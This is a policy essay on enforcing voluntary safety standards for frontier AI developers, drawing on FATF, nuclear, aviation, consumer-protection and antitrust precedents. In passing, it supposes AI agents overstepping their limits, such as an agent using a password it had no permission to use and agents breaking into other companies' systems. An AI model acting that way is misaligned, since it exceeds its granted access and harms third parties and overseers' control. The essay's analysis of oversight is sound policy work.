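FATF has accepted part of the criticism. In October 2024, it announced that it would prioritize reviewing its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors larger than $10 billion (FATF, 2024). It would normally leave out the least developed countries unless they posed a significant risk, and could give those it did review a two-year observation period. It expected these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the next round. Two years later, it also agreed to tailor its assessments to such countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

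An AI scheme could easily repeat the original mistake. A large developer can afford a compliance department that answers every request on time, while a small one with a less dangerous model might miss several paperwork deadlines. If the scheme names developers only for severe findings, and rates severity by possible harm, the small developer won't be named for late paperwork.

The second complaint is that countries pass laws to get off the list and then don't enforce them. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance that still do economic damage. FATF now puts more weight on whether a system works in practice, but the visit before removal only has to establish that reforms are under way and that the country can sustain them. It doesn't have to show that money laundering has fallen. AI assessors can do better on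 many requirements because they can test a repair directly, for instance by submitting a deliberately faulty model for release.

### Scores for AI developers

Nobody has yet publicly named an AI developer for failing an on-site assessment against a shared standard. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors. Few audited findings therefore exist to publish, and researchers and non-profits have instead scored developers mainly from public documents.

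*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check of a set of promises. Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models for dangers and protecting their weights. Wang and colleagues split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on only 76% of the 480 scores, largely because the commitments were vague. They then discussed the rest with their colleagues.

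OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. They did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%, with eight scoring zero.

A zero meant that the researchers had found too little public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. A developer could protect its model weights very well and still score zero if it didn't publish how. The method could also give too much credit. Several companies got full marks for watermarking images and audio because they don't make models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation.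 An on-site assessor could correct many of these errors, especially on weight security, where a developer has good reasons not to publish the evidence.

The AI Safety Index is broader in scope. For its July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
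| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

Mistral, which came last, signed the Paris Call four months later, so a signature on a safety declaration is weak evidence of good practice. The grades are themselves only moderately strong evidence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators. They did look beyond official policies where they could. Meta's written whistleblower policy scored reasonably well, but the index criticized the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

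Several projects track the promises that companies made in Seoul. The index has an indicator for them, and the non-profit SaferAI rates the safety frameworks that signatories agreed to publish. It last updated its ratings in July 2026. Two other trackers, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, are projects of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. When the index came out, neither had been updated since September 2025. Customers can't rely on a list whose updates may stop when its author moves on, so a naming scheme needs permanent staff and funding.

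There is little sign that poor scores have changed how developers behave. The clearest response is that more companies now answer the index's survey. In December, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies had taken part, a first for the index. Five responded again in 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, did not, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. Meta's poor grade may have encouraged it to do so, but American and European legal deadlines were also approaching, and other developers updated their frameworks at about the same time.

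However, the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped one of the most important promises, to pause development if their models approached dangerous limits. Three of the four had the best grades in the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. If a scheme judges developers only against their own promises, a developer can improve its result by promising less. The public record should therefore include every change to a developer's standard, with the old and new wording side by side.

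### What to publish, and when

It makes more sense for an AI scheme to name developers that leave a severe finding open past its deadline. A finding alone should not be enough, because a thorough assessor will find something wrong at almost any company. The public entry should state which requirement was not met, how many days the repair is overdue, and whether an interim safeguard is in place.

A private repair period of up to 90 days would keep most weaknesses hidden from attackers until the developer has fixed them. If the assessor confirms the repair in time, the scheme can publish the finding and the repair together. If the developer misses the deadline, the scheme should name the developer but withhold the technical details. For security problems, it should also withhold which requirement the developer failed, because even "access to model weights" would tell an attacker where to look.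 Customers would learn only that the developer has an overdue severe finding, which is enough to let them ask questions.

Developers may use security as an excuse to publish nothing. Wang and colleagues offer some evidence against that excuse, since at least one company had met each of their three indicators on weight security using public documents. After hearing from the developer, the assessor should decide which details are too dangerous to publish.

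Some problems are too urgent for a 90-day wait. If a developer's agents are breaking into other companies' systems, the assessor should be able to warn those companies and the relevant governments immediately, much as ICAO alerts states to the most serious safety concerns it finds. The contract has to permit these warnings in advance.

The developer needs a fair chance to correct facts and write a response, which the scheme would print beside the finding. Two or three weeks should be enough. Someone other than the assessor should rule on any remaining dispute, and the developer should not have a veto. FATF's members decide on listings by consensus, so a country with determined allies may be able to delay one. Developers that voted on naming each other would be similarly tempted to protect one another, so a small panel with no ties to them would be a better judge.

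A named developer might also sue for defamation. An assessor can reduce the risk by publishing facts it can prove. "On 3 March, 12 of 200 test tasks ended with an agent using a password it had no permission to use" is much easier to defend than "this company is reckless". In England, the publisher generally has to prove that a factual statement is true, although a company must first show serious financial loss. In the United States, a company that counts as a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

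The best protection against lawsuits is a contract in which the developer consents to publication and gives up the right to sue over findings made in good faith. Even a weak lawsuit can ruin a small non-profit, so the scheme should also pay for its assessors' legal defence. The contract should let the scheme publish overdue findings after a developer withdraws, so that developers can't avoid being named by leaving.

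### Developers that refuse to be assessed

Publicly naming developers could penalize those that cooperate most. Suppose developer A admits assessors, who record nine findings, while developer B refuses them. A newspaper that counts findings would report nine problems at A and none at B. B's customers might feel reassured, and A might not invite the assessors back.

The scheme can avoid this by listing every frontier developer, including those that never joined, and giving each a status:

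| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No overdue severe findings | An assessor has visited within the past year. Repairs may still be under way. |
| Severe finding overdue | The developer has missed a repair deadline. |
| Declined | The developer refused an assessment or did not answer a written invitation within 60 days. |
| Blocked by a government | The developer agreed, but its government prevented the assessment. |
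| Not yet invited | The scheme has not reached this developer. |

B would then appear as "declined" and A would probably have the best status on the list. The statement about B is also easy to defend in court, because the scheme can show the invitation it sent. A developer that admits assessors but refuses to let the scheme publish the result should also be listed as "declined", much as FATF reviews countries for holding back their evaluations.

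Publicly naming developers that refuse assessment will not always persuade them to accept it. The Future of Life Institute already names the companies that ignore its survey, yet four of the nine ignored it in 2026. An official scheme might do somewhat better, because an invitation backed by governments and large customers is harder to ignore than a questionnaire from a campaigning non-profit.

### Clearing a developer's name

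A developer has less reason to finish a repair if its reputation won't recover. Lagarda and Verastegui found that after leaving FATF's grey list, countries regained only 40–70% of the inflows they had lost, perhaps because banks had closed relationships that were expensive to rebuild. FATF's calendar can also delay removal from the list, because it announces decisions only in February, June and October. Côte d'Ivoire stayed on the list for four months after FATF found that it had substantially completed its plan, although part of that time was spent on FATF's on-site visit.

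An AI scheme could act much faster. Once the assessor has confirmed the repair, the scheme should change the developer's status within a few days and notify everyone who received the original notice. It should keep the old entry, marked with the date of the repair, so that customers can see whether a developer repeatedly misses deadlines. If the finding was wrong, the scheme should mark it as withdrawn and explain the error, since "repaired" would imply that the developer had been at fault.

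Countries that leave the grey list continue to work with FATF or its regional bodies on their remaining weaknesses. A developer should similarly have to report the fault if it returns, and the assessor should test for it again at the next visit. If the fault returns within a year, the developer should not get a second private repair period.

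## Penalties and incentives behind a voluntary standard

A developer that appears on a public list may still decide that the repair isn't worth making. If it weighs only cost, it will comply with a standard when

C < p × q × L

C is the cost of complying, including any delay to a release, p is the chance that an assessor detects a breach, q is the chance that a detected breach has consequences, and L is the loss those consequences would cause.

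Suppose compliance costs $40 million. If five of 200 records contain a breach, an assessor who checks 20 of them has a 41% chance of finding at least one, so p is 0.41. If half of detected breaches have consequences, q is 0.5. The developer's loss from those consequences, L, then has to exceed 40 ÷ (0.41 × 0.5), or about $195 million, before it has a financial reason to comply. If the only consequence were losing $25 million of sales after being publicly named, that would justify spending only about $5 million on compliance.

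Raising p and q is often easier than raising L. If the assessor checks 74 records, p rises to 0.9 and the necessary loss falls to about $89 million. If consequences also follow nine times out of ten, it falls to $49 million. A very large penalty can backfire because whoever has to impose it may hesitate. A government that relies on a developer's models for cyberdefence is unlikely to ban them, so the threat of a ban may have a huge L but a q close to zero.

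The formula leaves out several factors. Developers don't know p or q and may guess badly. They also have reasons to comply even if they wouldn't be caught, since a stolen model or a runaway agent would hurt them too, and some staff would refuse to work for a careless company. But penalties arrive later than the profits from an early release, so a company that expects a few months' lead to decide the market may not care much about a fine next year. The formula also omits harm to everyone else, so it can be used to predict when a developer will comply, but not to judge when it should.

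The most important omission for a voluntary standard is that the developer can leave. Suppose membership of a scheme is worth $50 million to a developer, through government contracts and cheaper insurance. If the scheme demands a $200 million penalty, the developer will leave and lose $50 million instead. The value of membership therefore limits L, unless some consequences still apply to developers that have left.

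### Chemical companies without penalties

The chemical industry tried a voluntary standard with almost no means of enforcing it. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association responded in 1988 by adopting Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that had begun in Canada. Members had to accept codes of practice, but they reported their own progress, and in its early years the programme had no compulsory outside checks or explicit penalties.

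*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Heavier polluters were more likely to join. King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. A likely reason is that a company could look responsible by joining, without paying for cleaner plants.

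The programme's record on accidents looks much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about 69% between 1988 and 2001. In a separate study of the same years, they estimated that it raised members' pollution by about 16%. Both estimates depend on statistical adjustments for companies' choice to join. Still, the contrast makes sense, because an explosion damages the company's own plant while pollution mostly harms other people. A voluntary AI standard may similarly do better at preventing the theft of model weights, which would seriously harm the developer, than at preventing misuse that harms other people.

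In the 2000s, the association made members hire outside auditors to certify their management systems. Economists have since studied the certified programme, but the effect of certification is hard to isolate because every member had to get certified, so members can only be compared with companies that chose not to join. The certificate also covers a company's routines and does not limit its emissions, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not limit what an AI model can do.

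### Nuclear operators with insurers and a regulator

American nuclear operators created a much stronger form of self-regulation after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each site roughly every two years. The team, which includes staff from other companies' plants, spends about two weeks watching people work and then rates the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but the industry's chief executives learn one another's results.

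Operators have financial reasons to care about these ratings. The industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires each operator to contribute more than $100 million per reactor if an accident anywhere in the country exhausts the primary insurance, so even a careful operator can lose money because of a badly run plant elsewhere.

Even so, peer pressure failed at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO criticised management for years without getting it to change. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry. The board acted only once the plant was losing money every day, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

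Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply in the two decades after INPO's creation, but the regulator also tightened its supervision in that period, so it is uncertain how much of the decline was due to INPO. Copying INPO would also be harder in AI. Most nuclear operators then had local monopolies and lost nothing by showing a colleague from another company how they worked. OpenAI would give up a lot by showing its training methods to a visitor from Google, which is a good reason to use assessors who don't work for a competitor. Shared liability is easier to copy. If developers had to contribute to a fund that paid for one another's accidents, each would have a reason to insist that the others fix any severe problems assessors found.

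### Who could make an AI developer worse off

Losing membership of an AI scheme would do a developer little harm unless buyers, insurers or governments treated members better than other developers. Developers would be under pressure to keep their membership in any country where this happened.

Governments can make assessment a condition of their contracts, including contracts with foreign developers. The Norwegian government, for instance, could refuse to buy a model from any developer that has missed the deadline for fixing a severe finding. This condition works best on developers that want government business, and it would be much stronger if several governments used it. But officials can also use purchasing power for other purposes, and a developer could lose contracts for being too cautious. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that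 the military wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

Insurers can charge more, or refuse cover, when a developer has not fixed a problem. Because their contracts work across borders, they can require assessments in countries where their own governments have no authority. But insurers have few past AI accidents to base prices on and may prefer to exclude AI risks altogether, in which case developers would get no discount for improving. The richest developers could also carry much of the risk themselves.

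Customer contracts could give developers a stronger incentive than the threat of lost sales, because they can make the penalty automatic. Suppose customers who together spend $1 billion a year with a developer have contracts that cut their fees by 10% while a severe finding is overdue. A repair that is 75 days late would cost the developer about $20 million, and no customer would have to switch supplier. The clause also raises q to nearly 1 for those customers. Small customers can rarely negotiate such terms, but large ones may soon ask for more evidence. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the Illinois law will reshape contracts with AI suppliers and buyers' checks on them.

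Threatening to cut off a developer's chips or cloud computing would be one of the strongest deterrents. A few companies supply most of the world, so the threat would reach developers in many countries. But the penalty is crude, because a developer without computers can't run safety tests or serve its existing customers. It would also affect companies unevenly, since Google designs its own chips and runs its own cloud, while smaller developers rent both, sometimes from a competitor.

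Sam Altman has proposed a US-led forum that would give access to AI models to countries and companies that follow its rules, and withhold it from those that don't. OpenAI's global affairs chief repeats the proposal in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). This would put pressure on countries that want American models, but much less on the American companies that make them.

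### How the FAA gives force to an international standard

A government that controls a valuable market can make other countries take an international standard seriously. The threat of a trading ban helped American inspectors get access to Chinese audits. Aviation uses a milder form of this pressure. ICAO writes the standards for supervising airlines but can't stop an airline from flying, while the FAA, the American aviation regulator, can restrict flights to the United States.

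The FAA began its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme in 1992. FAA staff visit a foreign aviation authority and check whether it supervises airlines to ICAO's standards. They assess the authority's laws, inspectors and licensing, not the individual airlines. A country that passes is rated Category 1, and one that fails is rated Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually continue their existing flights to the United States under closer scrutiny, but they can't add new ones. American airlines also can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers.

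The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines couldn't add routes to the United States, their most important foreign market, just as travel was recovering from the pandemic, and Delta had to stop selling seats on Aeroméxico's flights as its own. Mexico changed its aviation law, worked with FAA experts to fix the problems, and regained Category 1 in September 2023.

An AI penalty could work the same way. A developer with an overdue severe finding would be allowed to keep selling its current models in a market but not to launch new ones there. This would hurt a frontier developer, whose models become outdated within months, without cutting off existing customers. A government would find this penalty much easier to impose than a total ban, so q would be higher.

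Such a freeze would still require national law. The FAA can restrict flights because American law gives it authority over aircraft that enter the country, regardless of ICAO's powers. The EU probably has the closest equivalent for AI, since it can restrict a model that breaks the AI Act. An AI freeze would also be easier to evade than a flight ban. An airline has to land at an airport, but users may be able to reach a foreign model through the internet, and anyone who already has a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it.

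### When a broken promise becomes illegal

A developer's promise can have legal consequences even if no law required it. If a company tells the public that it tests every model and then skips some tests, it may have deceived its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 test, described in National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle*, the agency looks for a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them.

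The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that publishing the White House accord could allow the FTC to punish companies that break it. But the threat of FTC action gives developers another reason to write vague standards, because a promise of "robust" controls is much harder to disprove than a claim that staff review every serious alert within 24 hours.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can get an order against the company, often as part of a settlement, and then seek fines if the company breaks the order. For example, a 2012 order over Facebook's privacy promises required the company to have an outside assessor check its privacy programme every two years. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order. But the assessments had missed a serious failure. The assessor, PwC, reported in 2017 that Facebook's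 privacy controls were working, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already obtained data on tens of millions of users.

In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirms. The agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before. The reports don't show that either company broke a safety promise, and the FTC has not said that it is enforcing the accord.

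Under securities law, a developer that sells shares can similarly face claims if it misleads investors about a fact that matters to the share price. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle charges by the SEC, the American markets regulator, that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. Courts tend to dismiss claims over general statements such as "we take safety seriously", so a specific promise again creates more legal risk. American courts also generally don't hear private fraud claims over shares bought on foreign exchanges.

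People harmed by an AI system could instead sue the developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might eventually treat the accord as an industry custom and use it to judge companies that never signed. That could take years of litigation. Following a custom also wouldn't guarantee protection from liability. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most of their competitors didn't carry them.

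An assessor's findings would be strong evidence in a negligence case, because a finding left open past its deadline proves that the developer knew about the danger. This gives developers more reason to fix problems, but also a reason to refuse assessment or negotiate for mild wording. One compromise would be to keep the assessor's working notes out of court but let victims use any overdue finding.

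### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as versions of one template, with similar thresholds for computing power and revenue.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
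| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Outside audit | Not required | Probably not required | Every year from January 2028 |
| False statements | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk or compliance with the developer's safety framework | Similar ban | Similar ban, from January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

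Sources disagree about whether New York requires audits. WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough for its law to cover. The law firm Latham & Watkins finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit duty in either of the other two states. Latham's reading is probably more reliable. The firm adds that only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Illinois law.

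Illinois auditors will check each developer against its own safety framework, as under the White House accord. The developer publishes a redacted summary of the audit and gives the full report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* notes that the agency may also publish a list of compliant developers. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the law would require private auditors to make highly subjective judgements, which is a fair criticism of any framework that lacks measurable requirements.

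The penalties are large enough to make a developer hire an auditor but not to make it carry out an expensive repair. The most basic assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose costs $300,000–600,000, and the state would easily notice a missing audit, so a developer that expected a $1 million fine would save money by paying for the audit. The same developer would save money by paying the fine, or even several fines, if the alternative were a $40 million repair. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is much stronger, and would exceed the $195 million in the earlier example for any company with turnover above about $6.5 billion.

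Even so, these laws could help a voluntary international scheme. If a developer publishes a safety framework that adopts the scheme's standard, a materially false claim to have followed it could break state law. The law would apply to foreign developers that do enough business in the state, although a fine would be hard to collect from a company with no American assets. According to WTOP, state lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, and few large developers could ignore that much of the market.

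State law could also hinder foreign assessors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a new California law, AB 1405, that creates a register of AI auditors and prohibits unregistered people and companies from offering or carrying out AI audits. A British team might therefore have to register before assessing a developer in San Francisco.

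Federal law may replace some of these duties. The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws, including through an executive order that planned a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, according to Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would override some state rules on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In exchange, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer. The department could ask a federal judge to block a model that posed a near-term catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would go further. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in an emergency and let the government seek civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios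 floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### Why FINRA can punish its members

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have reportedly modelled their planned standards authority on FINRA, a private body that gets its power from federal law. In 1938 Congress allowed such bodies to register with the SEC, and it now requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join one. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public. FINRA can also fine brokers or bar them from the industry.

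The SEC supervises FINRA in return. It approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can discipline FINRA itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. The judges worried that a private body would otherwise use government power without government supervision.

An AI standards authority without compulsory membership or the backing of a regulator would be closer to the early Responsible Care programme. If it expelled Anthropic, Anthropic could keep selling the same models.

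In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Gadinis (2026) says the US Treasury has considered an AI version of FINRA that would report to a Treasury official. He objects that almost every federal agency now answers to the president, following a Supreme Court decision in June 2026. He prefers the model of international accounting standards. An industry club began writing these in 1973, but the SEC refused to recognise them until the club became more independent. In 2001 the club was replaced by a board whose full-time members had to give up their ties to accounting firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

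This is a promising route for AI, because a private body can write the standard while each government enforces it. The SEC could also grant the recognition in the American market that the accountants wanted, and it used this to demand independence. Governments could likewise require the AI companies to make their authority independent before accepting its certificates.

### Limits on punishing a competitor together

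Antitrust law, which protects competition, restricts what developers can do to one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

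A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was unsafe. An agreement between AI developers to delay new models could meet the same objection.

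If Nvidia, Microsoft and Google agreed to deny chips and cloud computing to a developer that failed an assessment, they would risk having their boycott ruled illegal. In the 1930s a group of American dress designers and manufacturers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. Their guild sent inspectors to shops, audited its members' books, held hearings and imposed fines. The Supreme Court ruled in 1941 that the boycott was illegal, even if the copying was also illegal.

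Courts have been more lenient about expelling members. In 1985 the Supreme Court declined to treat an office-supply cooperative's expulsion of a member shop as automatically illegal. The shop would first have to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. The more a developer needs its membership in an AI standards body, the better expulsion works as a penalty, but the greater the antitrust risk. A fair procedure would reduce that risk. The New York Stock Exchange lost a case in 1963 after making its members cut a Texas dealer's private telephone lines without giving him reasons or a hearing.

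AI companies have already faced one antitrust lawsuit over safety. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported him. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their argument that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs must prove there was an agreement, and public support for an idea is fairly weak evidence of one. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. A developer therefore takes much less antitrust risk if it decides alone to admit assessors and act on their findings.

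Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some safety conversations, while Altman replied that the companies could start without one. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, and thought the regulations would keep out competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also objected to a few companies writing the rules behind a waiver. Their concern is reasonable, since a large developer could easily afford an assessment whose cost would ruin a small one.

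Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law could deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Guidance from the antitrust authorities might reduce that fear, and most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred it to an exemption. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. A favourable answer wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing for three times their losses, although Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that courts may find such guidance persuasive.

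Congress has considered a narrow antitrust exemption. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let AI companies share information about threats such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The bill had reportedly become part of the annual defence bill by September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. As described, it would protect warnings about a dangerous model but not a joint decision to punish the model's developer. It also wouldn't protect the companies from competition law in Europe or elsewhere.

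The safest arrangement is probably to separate the verdict from the penalty. Developers could help draft the standard in meetings open to smaller competitors, without discussing prices or release dates. An independent panel would then decide whether a finding was overdue and publish the result. Each customer, insurer and cloud provider would decide for itself how to respond, and governments could impose penalties under their own laws. The drawback is a lower q, because a cloud provider that drops a developer on its own loses the business to a competitor that doesn't.

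## Developers and governments that stay outside

A voluntary scheme can assess only the developers that join it, and those with the most to fix have the most reason to stay out. Suppose membership is worth $50 million to any developer. Developer A already meets most of the standard and would have to spend $5 million to meet the rest. B would have to spend $40 million. C has weak security, doesn't monitor its agents, and would have to spend $200 million. A and B join, and C doesn't. The scheme changes A very little and B somewhat, but it doesn't change C, the most dangerous of the three.

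C may even gain from the scheme. If A and B hold back new models for two months to finish repairs, some of their customers may switch to C. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI said its September training pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and gave this as a reason for common standards. OpenAI benefits if its rivals slow down too, but any company that pauses alone has the same problem.

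Demanding voluntary schemes attract companies that already comply. Weakening the standard to attract more members doesn't solve the problem, because an undemanding scheme attracts companies that want a better reputation. Heavier polluters, for example, were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, but joining required little of them while nobody outside checked their progress. AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the White House accord is also undemanding because its six signatories promised only controls they already had. That may be slightly overstated, because before 2026 outside assessors had mostly tested the companies' models and not their internal controls.

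### Refusing, stalling and leaving

A developer may refuse to sign simply because it dislikes the wording. In July 2025, Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying that it created legal uncertainty. Refusing gained Meta less than it would have in a purely voluntary scheme, because the AI Act still applied to the company and it had to show compliance another way.

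A developer that signs and then refuses assessment does more damage than one that never signs, because it gains the reputation of a member without being assessed. The Paris Call makes this easy by supporting outside evaluation only "where appropriate". A scheme could prevent this by treating each developer as an applicant until its first assessment is complete, and forbidding applicants to advertise themselves as members.

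The hardest case is a participant that leaves after a bad finding, and the best-known example comes from nuclear safeguards. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two North Korean sites because its measurements didn't match the country's declaration. The next month North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. The notice period gave other governments time to negotiate, and after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. It left the treaty in 2003.

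A contract with an AI developer could require six months' notice of withdrawal and let assessors keep their access during that period. If the developer locked them out, a court would be more likely to award damages than to order the company to open its systems. The scheme should therefore publish the date of any overdue finding alongside the date the developer gave notice, so that readers can judge whether it left to avoid acting on the finding.

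### Who had signed what by December 2026

No leading developer has signed every major set of promises. The table includes a Chinese set from 2024 because listing only the Western ones would make Chinese companies look less committed than they are.

| Developer | Seoul commitments (2024) | Chinese industry commitments (2024) | White House accord (2026) | Paris Call (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
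| Google, Meta, xAI | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | Yes | No | No |

It is unclear why Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call. One possible reason is that the Paris Call asks for results in a public repository, while the accord lets a company keep its audit reports private. The declaration remains open, so either company could still join.

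In September 2026, seven weeks before the Paris Call, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing in a firmer statement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, names some of the signatories and several powers that didn't sign.

| Government | September statement | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes |
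| European Commission, Germany, Australia, Singapore, Spain | Yes | No |
| France | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom, Japan | No | Unclear |
| United States, China, India | No | No |

The British and Japanese entries are unclear because the Canadian and Dutch versions of the Paris Call list different governments. The Dutch list may record who attended the meeting rather than who signed. Al Bayan's Arabic report *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* names eight countries whose leaders joined France there. Those eight and France are the nine on the Dutch list, but the report counts only six as signatories.

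The absence of the United States and China matters more than the number of countries that signed. Tanner and colleagues report a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Most of the governments asking for mandatory tests have no leading developer at home, so they would bear little of the cost and could visit few of the important sites without another government's consent.

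### Why Washington resists binding rules

The American objection predates the accord. TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation* reports that Vice President JD Vance warned at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". The United States and Britain then declined to sign a declaration that asked for little more than open, ethical and safe AI. China supported it, according to DW (2025).

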